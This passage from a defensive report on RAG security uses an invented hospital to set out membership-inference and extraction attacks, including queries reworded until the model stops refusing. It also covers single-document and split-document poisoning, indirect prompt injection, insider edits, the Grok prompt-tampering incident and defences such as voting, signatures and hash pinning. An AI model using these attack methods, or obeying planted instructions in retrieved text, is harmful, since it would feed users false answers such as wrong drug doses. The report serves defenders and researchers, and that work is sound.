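Nouyep and colleagues also provide a filter that relabels the 41 risks according to six properties of a deployment. It can eliminate a risk, mark it as mitigated (less likely) or aggravated (greater in impact), or leave it as normal. It can also add a surface. A hospital engineer might give the answers below at a first attempt. The hospital and the answers are invented, but the effects follow the published rules.

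| Property | Possible values | Hospital's first answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Textual, graph-based, multimodal | Textual | Eliminates 5 risks specific to knowledge graphs or to images and other media |
| Ingestion source | Internal, authenticated, open | Internal | Mitigates 4 poisoning risks: R8, R11, R19, R20 |
| Network exposure | Isolated, internal, public | Internal | None |
| Memory | On, off | Off, since the assistant keeps no conversation history | Eliminates 1 risk |
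| Location of the language model | On premises, cloud, hybrid | Cloud | Aggravates 3 confidentiality risks |
| Agentic | Yes, no | Yes, since it calls the drug-interaction tool | Adds a surface, but no risks |

Six risks drop out, which leaves 35. Of these, 4 are mitigated, 3 are aggravated and 28 are normal.

The filter fails for this hospital in the second row. Nouyep and colleagues reason that trusted internal sources make poisoning less likely, which is sensible if the adversary is an outsider who can't add documents. But this hospital's internal sources are its 40 protocol editors and 6 pharmacists, and anyone who steals one of their passwords can add documents too. If insiders are in scope, the rule rates poisoning as less likely because of the same trust that an insider would abuse.

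The hospital should therefore override the rule and return R8, R11, R19 and R20 to normal. It can do this by running the filter once for each kind of adversary. For an outsider who can only ask questions, "internal" is a fair answer. For an insider, "authenticated" is better, because it records that people log in without implying that they are honest. For a compromised content vendor, the answer is "open", the value Nouyep and colleagues use for untrusted third-party suppliers. "Authenticated" and "open" give identical results, since only "internal" triggers a rule. "Normal" means the filter has made no adjustment, so the hospital still has to judge how likely each risk is.

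The answer about memory should also change to "on", which restores the eliminated risk. Although Nouyep and colleagues define the property as conversation history, which the assistant does not keep, the notes that the AI scribe drafts also serve as a kind of memory. With both corrections, the insider profile has 36 risks, of which 3 are aggravated, 33 are normal and none are mitigated.

The last row shows a different gap, because the catalogue has no attacks or risks for the surface added when the assistant is classed as agentic. Whether a tool that only looks up interactions makes the assistant agentic is debatable, but the count is the same either way. A compromised drug-interaction tool could show clinicians a dangerous combination as safe, and nothing in the hospital's profile would prompt anyone to consider that possibility.

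That gap is part of a wider one in supply-chain coverage. Nouyep and colleagues rated their catalogue's coverage as partial when they compared it with OWASP's 2025 list. The catalogue includes poisoning through documents but leaves out training-time attacks and vulnerable plug-ins. They match only R8 and R11 to supply chain, and the "internal" answer marks both as less likely. Of the six items in the hospital's supplier inventory, only the licensed documents clearly fall within this coverage, so the hospital itself has to add the embedding model, the generator, the tool, the scribe and the index software.

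### A grid of adversaries and components

The hospital still needs a list of adversaries drawn from its own records, whichever of these schemes it uses. The grid below combines the write-access table with the supplier inventory. R means the adversary can read the component's contents, W that they can change them, and S that they supply the component or something that goes into it. Each row is a role, and one person may hold several. Another team can reuse the grid by replacing the rows and columns with its own and filling in each cell from permission records and contracts.

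| Adversary | Documents | Labels | Index | System prompt | Patient notes | Embedding model | Generator | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | – | – | – | – | W, by speaking to the scribe | R | – | – |
| Clinician | R | – | – | – | R, W | R | – | – |
| Pharmacist or protocol editor | R, W | – | – | – | – | R | – | – |
| Holder of the synchronisation password | R, W | – | – | – | – | R | – | – |
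| Label owner | R | R, W | – | – | – | R | – | – |
| Index administrator | R | R | R, W | – | – | R | – | – |
| Developer | – | – | – | R, W | – | R | – | – |
| Installing engineer | – | – | – | – | – | R, W | – | W, settings |
| Content vendor | S | – | – | – | – | R | – | – |
| Drug-data publisher | S | – | – | – | – | R | – | S |
| Holder of the model repository account | – | – | – | – | – | R, S | – | – |
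| Hosting company | R, retrieved passages | – | – | R | R, notes in prompts | R | S | – |
| Tool company | – | – | – | – | – | R | – | S |
| Scribe company | – | – | – | – | R, S | R | – | – |
| Database company | – | – | S | – | – | R | – | – |

Each W or S marks a possible way to change an answer, and each R marks a possible leak or something that could help an attacker prepare. The embedding column has an R in every row because the model is public, so the hospital has no reason to assume that an attacker can't study its retriever. The hosting company's row has three more Rs because everything in a prompt passes through its servers. The drug-data publisher has an S in two columns because the monographs and the tool both use its data.

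The hospital probably can't examine all fifteen rows in equal depth. It can group rows that need similar controls, such as those for the four kinds of staff who edit documents, labels or the index, but it should keep at least one adversary for each W and S that could lead to a dangerous answer. The scope statement of its evaluation should list any row it sets aside and give the reason.

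## Attacks from outside through queries and planted documents

An outsider can attack a RAG system by asking it questions or by planting a document where the system will index it. Questions mainly threaten confidentiality, because the answers reveal something about the knowledge base, while planted documents mainly threaten integrity. The two methods need different kinds of access, and one of the attacks below needs both.

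### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in the knowledge base. In a guessing game that models this attack, a referee tosses a coin and adds a document to the knowledge base only if it lands heads. The attacker has a copy of the document but can't see the knowledge base, so they question the system and guess whether the document was added. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the further the attacker's success rate rises above that, the more the system leaks.

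Mu and colleagues explain that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when its knowledge base contains the material in question, so its answers can leak whether a particular document is in the knowledge base. In *E-MIA* (2026), the attacker writes exam questions from the document, marks the system's answers, and concludes that the document is present if the score reaches a threshold.

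*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in the store using only five questions. The attacker asks open questions that resemble ordinary requests for information, splits the answers into separate claims, and uses another model to check which claims follow from the document. On three public research collections, the attack reaches an AUC of up to 0.991. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a document in the store above one that isn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An earlier attack using yes-or-no questions reached 0.915.

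Even an accurate attack produces many false alarms if few of the tested documents are in the store. For example, if an attacker tests 1,000 documents and only 10 are in the store, an attack that catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives about 10 correct results and 50 wrong ones. The attack is more dangerous when used on a single document that the attacker already suspects is there.

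The attacker already has the document's text, so they learn only that it is in the store. That is hardly a secret for the hospital's licensed guidelines, but it would matter if someone indexed patients' letters. Some attackers start with more than one document. The best-informed adversary in *DCMI* (2025) already holds part of the store, for example 1,000 samples. A threat model should record any such advantage under the attacker's knowledge.

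These questions are hard to detect because they look normal. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 as a detector, it caught about 6% of them. Mirabel, a detector that flags questions unusually close to one document, caught more but also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. Rewriting the questions, reordering the passages and adding noise to the output didn't stop the attack either. On one 14-billion-parameter model, the attack's AUC stayed around 0.90.

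Arzanipour and colleagues describe a differentially private retriever, which formally guarantees that the presence of any one document has little effect on what users can observe. The hospital would struggle to use it for pharmacy notices, because a single recall notice is supposed to change the answer.

### Extracting the text itself

In an extraction attack, the attacker recovers documents they have never seen. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide the attacker's query into two parts. One part resembles the wanted material, so that the retriever fetches it, and the other instructs the generator to reproduce the retrieved text.

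He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how much an ordinary user could take this way. They loaded 1,000 medical questions and answers into a store, retrieved ten records per query, and instructed four models not to disclose them. Retrieving every record once would take at least 100 queries. After 300, the attack had recovered the following shares nearly word for word:

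| Model | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.4% |

The same attack recovered nothing without the store, so the text came from retrieval rather than the models' training. All four models have since been replaced, and these rates may not hold for the newer ones.

The attack rewords its queries until the model stops refusing. Once it has recovered a record, it queries related subjects to find similar ones. Five other attacks recovered nothing in 13 of their 15 trials against the three commercial models. A tester who had used only those five would probably have concluded that the instruction not to disclose records was working.

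He and colleagues then tried stronger defences. Summarising the records before passing them to the generator ended word-for-word copying, but the extracted summaries kept most of the meaning, and a judge model preferred the resulting answers to normal ones only about 20% of the time. Raising the similarity required for retrieval helped little. The attack still recovered almost a quarter of the records in its first 100 queries at a setting that removed about half of the relevant documents. A filter that compared answers with the stored text detected nothing once the attacker had the model disguise its output.

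Rate limits make extraction slower. Even if each of the hospital's 12,000 documents were a single passage, retrieving them all five at a time would take at least 2,400 questions. At a hypothetical limit of 50 questions a day per account, that would take 48 days, or less with several accounts. The same limit would not hinder the membership inference attack that Nguyen and colleagues designed to work with few queries.

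The strongest protection is to search only documents the user is allowed to read, because the generator can't repeat a passage it never received. The hospital's retriever does this with permission labels, which works only if the labels are right. Encryption protects against a different attacker, one who can read the storage. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, encrypt private text and its embeddings and prove that such an attacker learns nothing useful. The proof doesn't cover an authorised user's questions, since the system decrypts the documents to answer them.

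Few public incidents match these experiments exactly, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The most direct evidence they cite comes from researchers' attacks on working products. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* reports extracting stored text from 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with at most two queries each. Another study, *GPTs-Filtor*, found leaked files in 618 of 1,331 such versions.

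### What a planted document has to achieve

For a planted text to work, the retriever must select it for the question the attacker is targeting, and the generator must then use its claim in the answer or follow its instructions. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this two-stage account to *PoisonedRAG* and a similar attack. In *PoisonedRAG*, one part of each planted text serves retrieval and the other makes the false claim. The retrieval part can repeat the expected question, since few passages are closer to a question than one that contains it.

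Getting an assistant to "believe" planted text and getting it to "obey" planted text are different attacks. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish planted text that serves as misleading evidence from planted text that carries instructions, which is indirect prompt injection. In an invented example, a web page that overstates a drug's maximum dose is misleading evidence, like the false cooling time in the pump manual. A page containing an instruction to leave out warnings is an injection. A scanner that looks for commands might catch the injection but would miss the wrong dose.

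How well an injection works depends heavily on the model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a direct, instruction-style injection on three sets of questions and found that it succeeded 91–99% of the time against GPT-5.2 but only 34–43% against DeepSeek-V4-flash. Telling GPT-5.2 to treat retrieved text sceptically reduced the rate to 14–23%.

### From five planted texts to one

*PoisonedRAG* reported a success rate of about 90% with five planted texts for each target question. Planting several near-copies makes it more likely that at least one reaches the prompt and can crowd out genuine passages. But an outsider may be able to make only one edit to a public page, so the attacks published in 2026 use fewer texts.

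In DenialRAG, the attacker plants one passage of at most 100 words that presents the correct answer as a mistake and gives an invented reason for preferring the wrong one. The attacker needs to know the question and its correct answer but has no access to the retriever or generator.

ToxicRAG, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), also uses one document per question and gives the attacker the same limited access. Each document presents the false answer as new knowledge, with invented events and authorities to explain why the old answer no longer holds.

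InceptionRAG splits a false claim between two documents. In one example, the first document says that Argentina won the football tournament at the 2016 Olympics, and the second says that the winner of that tournament also won the 2018 World Cup. Neither says that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, but a model that reads both can infer this. The attacker may also send the target system up to 25 trial queries per question.

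All three studies used questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions often require facts from several documents) and MS-MARCO. The table gives the success rates with no defence in place, in that order.

| Attack | Planted per question | Trial queries to the target | Generator | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* cut to one text, as tested by Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | None | Mistral-7B | 68 / 73 / 61 |
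| The same | 1 | None | GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30 |
| DenialRAG | 1 | None | Mistral-7B | 89 / 94 / 86 |
| DenialRAG | 1 | None | GPT-5.5 | 44 / 44 / 31 |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | None | Four models with 4–8 billion parameters | 86–91 / 74–80 / 61–63 |
| InceptionRAG | 2 | Up to 25 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88 / 90 / 83 |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, so a response that mentions the false claim in order to reject it would still count. Lu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a judge model decides whether the answer adopts the claim, but their stores are small. For Natural Questions, they kept only 115–127 genuine passages from a collection of about 2.7 million and added 100 planted ones. Nearly half the passages in that store were therefore planted. Their MS-MARCO store had 9,139 genuine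 passages, and the success rate there was the lowest of the three.

Zhang and colleagues searched stores of millions of passages, but their attacker has more help, partly from tuning the attack to each question. Without that tuning, success on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to 50%, 65% and 22%. An outsider who can plant a document but can't question the assistant would have a success rate closer to those figures. The planted documents also end in optimised phrases that make the claims sound authoritative. Without these phrases, the split falsehood alone succeeded 42%, 66% and 40% of the time.

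A newer model can still be vulnerable. DenialRAG scored lower against GPT-5.5, but Zhurekbay and colleagues found that another false statement, worded as a recent update, succeeded against the same model on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions. InceptionRAG may benefit from stronger reasoning. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's ability to combine the two documents.

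### Putting entry back into the calculation

In each of these experiments, the researchers put the text into the store themselves. Lu and colleagues say their work does not cover whether a real deployment would allow this, so a defender has to assess whether an attacker could do the same in their own system.

Three things must happen for a planted text to cause harm, which here means that a user receives the attacker's answer. The text gets in, the retriever selects it, and the answer follows it. The probability that it gets in and is retrieved is P(in) × P(retrieved | in), where the bar means "given that". Multiplying by the probability that the answer follows, given both earlier events, covers all three. Since a text can't be retrieved unless it is in the store, "in and retrieved" shortens to "retrieved":

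`P(harm) = P(content gets in) × P(retrieved | in) × P(answer follows | retrieved)`

With invented values for an outsider, including a 0.05 chance of entry, this gives 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4%. For someone authorised to edit the store, entry is certain, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%. That is twenty times as high, with the same retriever and generator.

The 0.05 probability is for one attempt. If an outsider makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one text gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This raises the risk to roughly 31%, even if only one text gets in. Limiting how much an outsider can submit therefore matters as much as reviewing each submission well.

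A published success rate already combines the last two factors, so a defender should multiply it by the chance of entry alone. The MS-MARCO results from Lu and colleagues allow a rough separation of the two for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Planted text in the top 5 | Answer followed | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 0.94 |
| *PoisonedRAG* with one text | 88% | 37% | 0.42 |

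ToxicRAG's planted texts reached the prompt less often but were far more convincing when they did. The division is approximate because the retrieval figures count any planted text, including text written for a different question.

The factors may also depend on one another. Repeating the question in a planted text can improve retrieval but make the text look odd to a reviewer, which lowers its chance of entry. Texts that pass a strict review may be more persuasive than those that fail. Multiplying the highest values of each factor from separate experiments is therefore unsafe, because there may be no single text that achieves all three.

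The factors also differ by route. Members of the public can't add to the hospital's 12,000 documents, so their chance of entry there is low. But a patient's words can enter the notes through the AI scribe, and the notes don't have to rank in the top 5.

### Defences after a planted text gets in

Reviewing material before indexing lowers the first factor. Most published defences assume the text is already in the store. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of these defences. The table shows DenialRAG's success rate against each, with the question sets in the same order as before.

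| Defence | What it does | Mistral-7B (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 / 94 / 86 | 69 / 77 / 62 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before retrieval | 78 / 95 / 70 | 55 / 77 / 48 |
| InstructRAG | Tells the generator to be sceptical | 86 / 92 / 84 | 19 / 28 / 19 |
| TrustRAG | Filters out passages that conflict with other passages or with what the model knows | 53 / 73 / 41 | 36 / 55 / 33 |
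| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 77 / 86 / 75 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote | 17 / 37 / 17 | 15 / 37 / 8 |

Rewording the question does little, because a planted text on the right subject stays relevant however the user phrases it. Scepticism and reconciliation work much better on the stronger model, but the tests used public trivia questions, which a large model can often answer from memory. The hospital's assistant answers questions about local protocols and this week's shortages, which its generator has never seen, so it would have much less to check a false passage against.

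TrustRAG and RobustRAG both cut the attack success rate substantially on the two models, but only RobustRAG kept it below 40% on every set of questions. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then takes a vote, so one planted passage among five controls only one vote. However, the method needs several genuine passages that contain the answer. If a recall notice is the only document on its subject, the vote could discard its correct information as easily as a planted falsehood.

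The table also understates what a determined attacker could do, because the DenialRAG attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and doesn't try to get round it. An attacker who could plant three of the five passages would win RobustRAG's vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, InceptionRAG, against five content filters that remove suspicious passages before the generator sees them. The filters check for signs such as unusual attention patterns inside the model, repeated keywords and contradictions between passages. InceptionRAG is harder to detect because neither of its two documents contains the whole falsehood, and if a filter still blocks it, the attacker searches for wording that passes. Without filters, the attack succeeded on 83–90% of questions. AVFilter, which examines attention patterns, reduced this to 60–75%, and RAGDefender reduced it to 24–42%. None of the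 five filters stopped the attack on all three question sets.

As a countermeasure, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each document separately and took a majority vote, so that it never processed the two halves together. This lowered the attack's success rate but also reduced accuracy on HotpotQA's ordinary questions, many of which need facts from two documents. The hospital would face the same loss of accuracy whenever a safe dose depends on both a drug monograph and a local protocol.

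## Insiders who alter data sources

An insider can already write to the store, so the only uncertainties are whether the system will retrieve the altered text and how the generator will respond to it. Editing a document that already ranks highly makes retrieval more likely, because the altered text keeps the original's place in the search results. The hospital's defence therefore depends on who is allowed to change which documents, who else must approve a change, and how soon someone notices it.

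### Who holds the write access

A malicious employee knows the hospital's habits. A pharmacist, for example, knows which notices clinicians rely on and which ones nobody rereads. But she can change only what her role allows, and her changes will appear in the log under her name unless the pharmacists share a login.

Someone who has stolen a pharmacist's password gets the same permissions as she has but usually knows less about how the pharmacy works. The log records the thief's changes under her name, so an investigator who checks only the log may accuse an innocent pharmacist. Requiring a code from her phone at login would hinder the thief, but not a pharmacist who alters the data herself.

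Mistakes by insiders are probably far more common than sabotage, and the same controls can catch both. But someone who mistypes a dose isn't trying to evade a check, so a check that catches mistakes well may still fail against a saboteur.

The hospital's synchronisation account writes to 9,000 documents, and no one remembers making its changes. One altered monograph in a large nightly delivery would be hard to spot. If the account belongs to an AI agent, an attacker may not need to steal its password, because the agent may follow an instruction hidden in a document. Agents can also delegate their authority to other agents, which makes their access harder to revoke. *VERA* (2026) proposes signed records of each delegation, so that an operator who withdraws one agent's authority can work out which others should lose theirs.

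### What an insider can change

The table gives an invented case at the hospital for each kind of change.

| Change | Example | What clinicians may get | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | A protocol editor uploads a second dosing protocol with a false dose | Two conflicting doses, or only the false one | One extra document under the editor's name |
| Edit in place | A pharmacist changes the dose in an existing notice | The false dose, cited to a familiar source | A new version; the number of documents stays the same |
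| Delete | A pharmacist removes a recall notice | Older advice, or no answer | One document fewer |
| Relabel | A label owner restricts a recall notice, or an editor redates an old protocol | No warning, or outdated advice that looks current | Changed metadata; the text stays the same |
| Change the system prompt | A developer tells the generator to prefer local protocols to pharmacy notices | A different emphasis in every answer | Nothing in the document store |

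An insider could mislead the system by adding documents that contain nothing false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an attack that fills the prompt with long, relevant passages, leaving no room for an important exclusion clause. An insider could use the same method to keep a recall notice out of the prompt.

Editing an existing document is harder to detect, because altering a number barely changes the embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) made 174 changes to figures in 12 passages written in the style of government documents. With one small embedding model, the altered passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 to the originals. Raising one tax deduction by $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998. An altered notice will therefore appear in almost the same searches as the original, and a filter that looks for unusual embeddings is unlikely to flag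 it.

Patil also offers a proof. If an embedding is the average of n token representations and a new number changes t of them, then the embedding moves by at most:

`‖E(d') − E(d)‖ ≤ (t / n) × B`

Here d is the original passage, d' the altered one, and B the largest change in any single token's representation. The size of the number doesn't appear in the formula, so a change of $50,000 may move the embedding no further than a change of $1. But the proof assumes that only the number's own tokens change. In a transformer, the usual design for embedding models, each token's representation depends on the tokens around it, so the others can shift too, which makes the measurements better evidence than the proof.

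### Grok's system prompt

The last row of the table has a well-documented parallel. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One question was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

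xAI explained in a statement, which 404 Media reproduces, that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for such changes. In a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, xAI said the process "was circumvented in this incident". It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, undertook to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This was the second such episode that year. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

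The motive is unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved. The DeepLearning.AI article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company didn't identify the person or disclose how they had made the change. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is poor evidence. The press reports rely on xAI's word that an employee acted without permission, and the quoted statements don't rule out a stolen account.

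The Grok case is relevant to the hospital because somebody bypassed an existing review process. If a developer can edit the live prompt directly, nothing enforces review. Users noticed Grok's behaviour quickly because its answers were plainly off the subject, but the developer's line in the hospital example would produce sensible-looking answers and might stay in place for months. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders notice changes, provided the published text is the one in use.

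### One false passage among five

An edit can do more damage than an addition, as an invented example shows. A clinician asks for the maximum dose of a drug, and the retriever returns five passages. If the drug is common, all five may state the dose. If a shortage has just forced a change, only one pharmacy notice may state the new dose, while the other four mention the drug without giving a figure. The last column of the table shows what a defence that takes a vote among the passages would conclude.

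| Situation | True dose | False dose | No dose | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common drug, one false passage added | 4 | 1 | 0 | True dose |
| Single notice, one false passage added | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| Single notice, edited in place | 0 | 1 | 4 | False dose |
| Single notice, deleted | 0 | 0 | 5 | No answer |

The false passage is one of five whether the insider adds it or creates it by editing the notice. Editing the only notice also removes the one statement that could have contradicted the false passage, so the vote is unanimous for the wrong dose. Patil makes the same objection to RobustRAG, the voting defence that performed best against DenialRAG. Four true passages don't guarantee a correct answer either, because an ordinary generator doesn't count votes, and DenialRAG often succeeded with a single planted passage.

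*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how edited passages affect a small system that gives three passages to an 8-billion-parameter model. Simple rules replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a "not". The table's second column covers questions the model had answered correctly before the edits, and the third covers all answers.

| Passages edited | Correct answers lost | Answers that contained the altered text |
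|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% |

Refusals accounted for much of the damage, and they increased as more passages were altered. More than half of the answers that repeated the altered text also described the information as insufficient, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model's answer is free of the falsehood.

Fasolino had told the model to answer only from the passages, as many operators do to prevent hallucination. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it refused to answer all 147 times. Without passages, when it could use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% of its answers right. A generator under that instruction is therefore unlikely to reject a false dose, even if it learned the true one in training. The study used only 37 distinct questions, so the percentages are rough. Its automatic rules were also cruder than the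 edits of a pharmacist who knows what a plausible dose looks like.

### What RAGShield tested

RAGShield is one of the few published defences to treat insiders as a separate adversary. Patil's first version, from April 2026, checks the signature on each incoming document and compares its content with what the store already holds. The test used 500 passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The attack documents, in groups of 15, 10, 10, 8 and 20, represented five tiers of adversary, from outsiders who couldn't sign a document to insiders who could.

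Signatures alone made little difference to insiders, whose attacks succeeded 8–11% of the time with signatures and 8–13% with no defence. The full system reduced the rate to 0%. Patil also tried 20 in-place replacements in addition to the 63 documents, and these succeeded 17.5% of the time despite the full system. The content checks ran only on new documents, so nothing compared a replacement with the text it replaced.

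The test was small, so the true success rate could be above zero even though no attempt succeeded. Patil simulated the signatures and the competing defences, and the work is a single-author preprint.

The first version also claims a limit on how often attacks can succeed once some of the documents carry signatures. If p is the share of documents with a valid signature, the claim is:

`success with signatures ≤ (1 − p) × success without them`

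Suppose the hospital's vendor documents and local protocols are signed but its 500 pharmacy notices are not. Then p, the signed fraction, is 11,500 / 12,000, or about 96%. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time without signatures, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.7% with them. But when a clinician asks about a recall, only the unsigned notices can answer, so signing the other 11,500 documents does not reduce the attack's 40% success rate.

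The formula could hold as an average if attackers picked their targets at random from the whole store, but insiders pick the question first. The formula also fails if every document has a signature, because it then predicts no successful attacks, even though an insider with a valid key can sign a false notice. In the revised version, Patil accepts this last point and says that signatures alone give no protection against such an insider.

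That revised version replaces the main experiment. Its system extracts each number from a passage, along with what the number refers to, and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the store. For example, if a passage gives the standard tax deduction for a single person as $15,500 and three other sources give $15,000, the system blocks the passage. Patil tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax authority, with 430 altered figures in three new tiers.

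| Tier | Change | Attacks | Passed a check on embeddings | Passed RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3-H | Amount raised by $100 to $1,000 | 258 | 81.8% | 0% |
| T6 | Amount raised by $1 | 86 | 81.4% | 0% |
| T-TEMPORAL | Amount lowered by about 3%, to imitate an earlier year's figure | 86 | 81.4% | 0% |

These results don't cover the case of the single pharmacy notice, because Patil altered only the 86 kinds of figure, out of 199 in the passages, that appeared in at least two places. If a figure appears in no other source, the system marks it as unverified and lets it through. An insider who edits the only authoritative passage would therefore probably succeed against the revised version too.

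The 0% is the share of altered passages that got past the check, not the share of wrong answers. Patil ran only eight questions through a generator, which was very small. The generator gave the altered figure all eight times without the defence and the correct figure seven times with it. In a separate test, an adversary who knew how the software extracted numbers got 43 of 139 altered figures past it by writing them differently.

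Patil reports no false alarms on 100 harmless passages, but these were general encyclopedia text with no government figures for the system to check. False alarms are more worrying when the information has genuinely changed. The first document to announce a new dose will disagree with every older one, so RAGShield would treat it as suspicious. Patil partly solves this for taxes with a calendar of expected updates, but drug recalls don't follow a schedule.

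### Permissions and a second approver

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. At the hospital, the synchronisation account could write only to the licensed folder, and protocol editors only to their own department's protocols. This limits what a thief can do with any one stolen password. It takes some administrative work, because people change jobs and need exceptions, and it can't stop the pharmacist from falsifying notices, since her job requires permission to write them.

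Requiring a second person's approval addresses the insider more directly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, tested a version of this for RAG systems that work offline and receive their documents in signed packs. A single key was enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting a passage required signatures from several editors. Together with checks on hashes, version order and withdrawn keys, this requirement rejected all 12 attacks that broke the update rules. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and both work for securagen.ai, a company that sells software in this area.

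If one person can add documents without approval, that person can add false ones. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that a pack signed with the publisher's own key passed every check even though it contained 150 false passages, five for each of 30 questions. For anything that states a dose, the hospital should require approval of additions too, and apply the same rule to permission labels, dates and the system prompt.

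Reviewing every change takes time. If the pharmacy makes 30 changes a week (an invented figure) and a colleague spends five minutes on each, that's two and a half hours of a pharmacist's week. An urgent recall can't wait for review, so the hospital would need an emergency route that publishes the notice at once and sends it for review within, say, an hour. An insider may use that route, so someone should count how often people take it. Approvers also get tired and may stop reading after 30 harmless changes in a row, so the approval screen should show the old and new numbers side by side.

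### Version history and pinned hashes

A version history lets the pharmacy see what changed and restore the earlier text, but only if somebody checks it. Reviewing a random sample of changed notices each week would take little work and make secret edits riskier for the insider.

Hash pinning makes the check automatic. When two people approve a notice, the system records its hash, and the indexer refuses any file whose hash isn't on the approved list. This blocks unapproved edits, including those by an administrator with direct access to the storage. Every legitimate correction, however small, needs a new hash. The hash also has to cover the metadata, or a label owner could hide a recall notice without changing its hash.

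An insider could replace a notice with an old version that gives last year's dose. The old version also has a valid hash, so it would be accepted unless the system also tracks which version is current. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* handles this with an expiry date and a sequence number that must increase with each pack.

The same work shows how an ordinary programming mistake can make such a check fail. The software accepted a signature made with any key it trusted, but it checked only the key named in the pack for withdrawal. A pack signed with a withdrawn key could therefore be accepted if it named the current key. The researchers found the error in review, fixed it and repeated their tests.

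### When the text is right and the embedding is wrong

The hospital's two index administrators can change the stored embeddings without altering any document or hash. If a recall notice's embedding no longer matches its text, the system will stop retrieving the notice for the questions it answers and can retrieve an irrelevant passage instead.

The obvious audit recomputes each embedding from the text and compares it with the stored one. They rarely match exactly, because different computers round numbers differently and databases compress embeddings to save space. The audit therefore accepts small differences, and an attacker can work within them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated how much this gives away. For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and its closest competitor. The margin is:

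`m(q) = θ_c − θ_g`

If the audit accepts differences up to an angle α, an attacker can turn the competitor towards the question by α and outrank the correct passage whenever the margin m(q) is less than α. On one large set of questions, the median margin was 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with another. Among questions where the correct passage originally ranked first, an audit that accepted differences of about 2.6° left 25% and 17% open to attack, respectively. Heavily compressed storage needs tolerances of tens of degrees, which left nearly every question open to attack.

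They also attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 altered embeddings passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the target questions.

A safer approach is to rebuild the index from the approved text and discard the stored embeddings. Recomputing the 57,638 embeddings took less than five minutes on a laptop with a small model, so the hospital could probably do this every night. Overwriting the stored embeddings without first comparing them with the new ones would fix the index but erase the signs of tampering. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore compare the two sets before overwriting, using the compressed codes rather than a loose tolerance. Neither step helps if someone has also altered the embedding model.

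### Contradiction checks

Software can also compare a new statement with what the store already contains. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried a small model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On edits that changed a single fact, it scored an AUC of 0.18, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It classified a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original, probably because almost all the words matched. It also quarantined a harmless addition.

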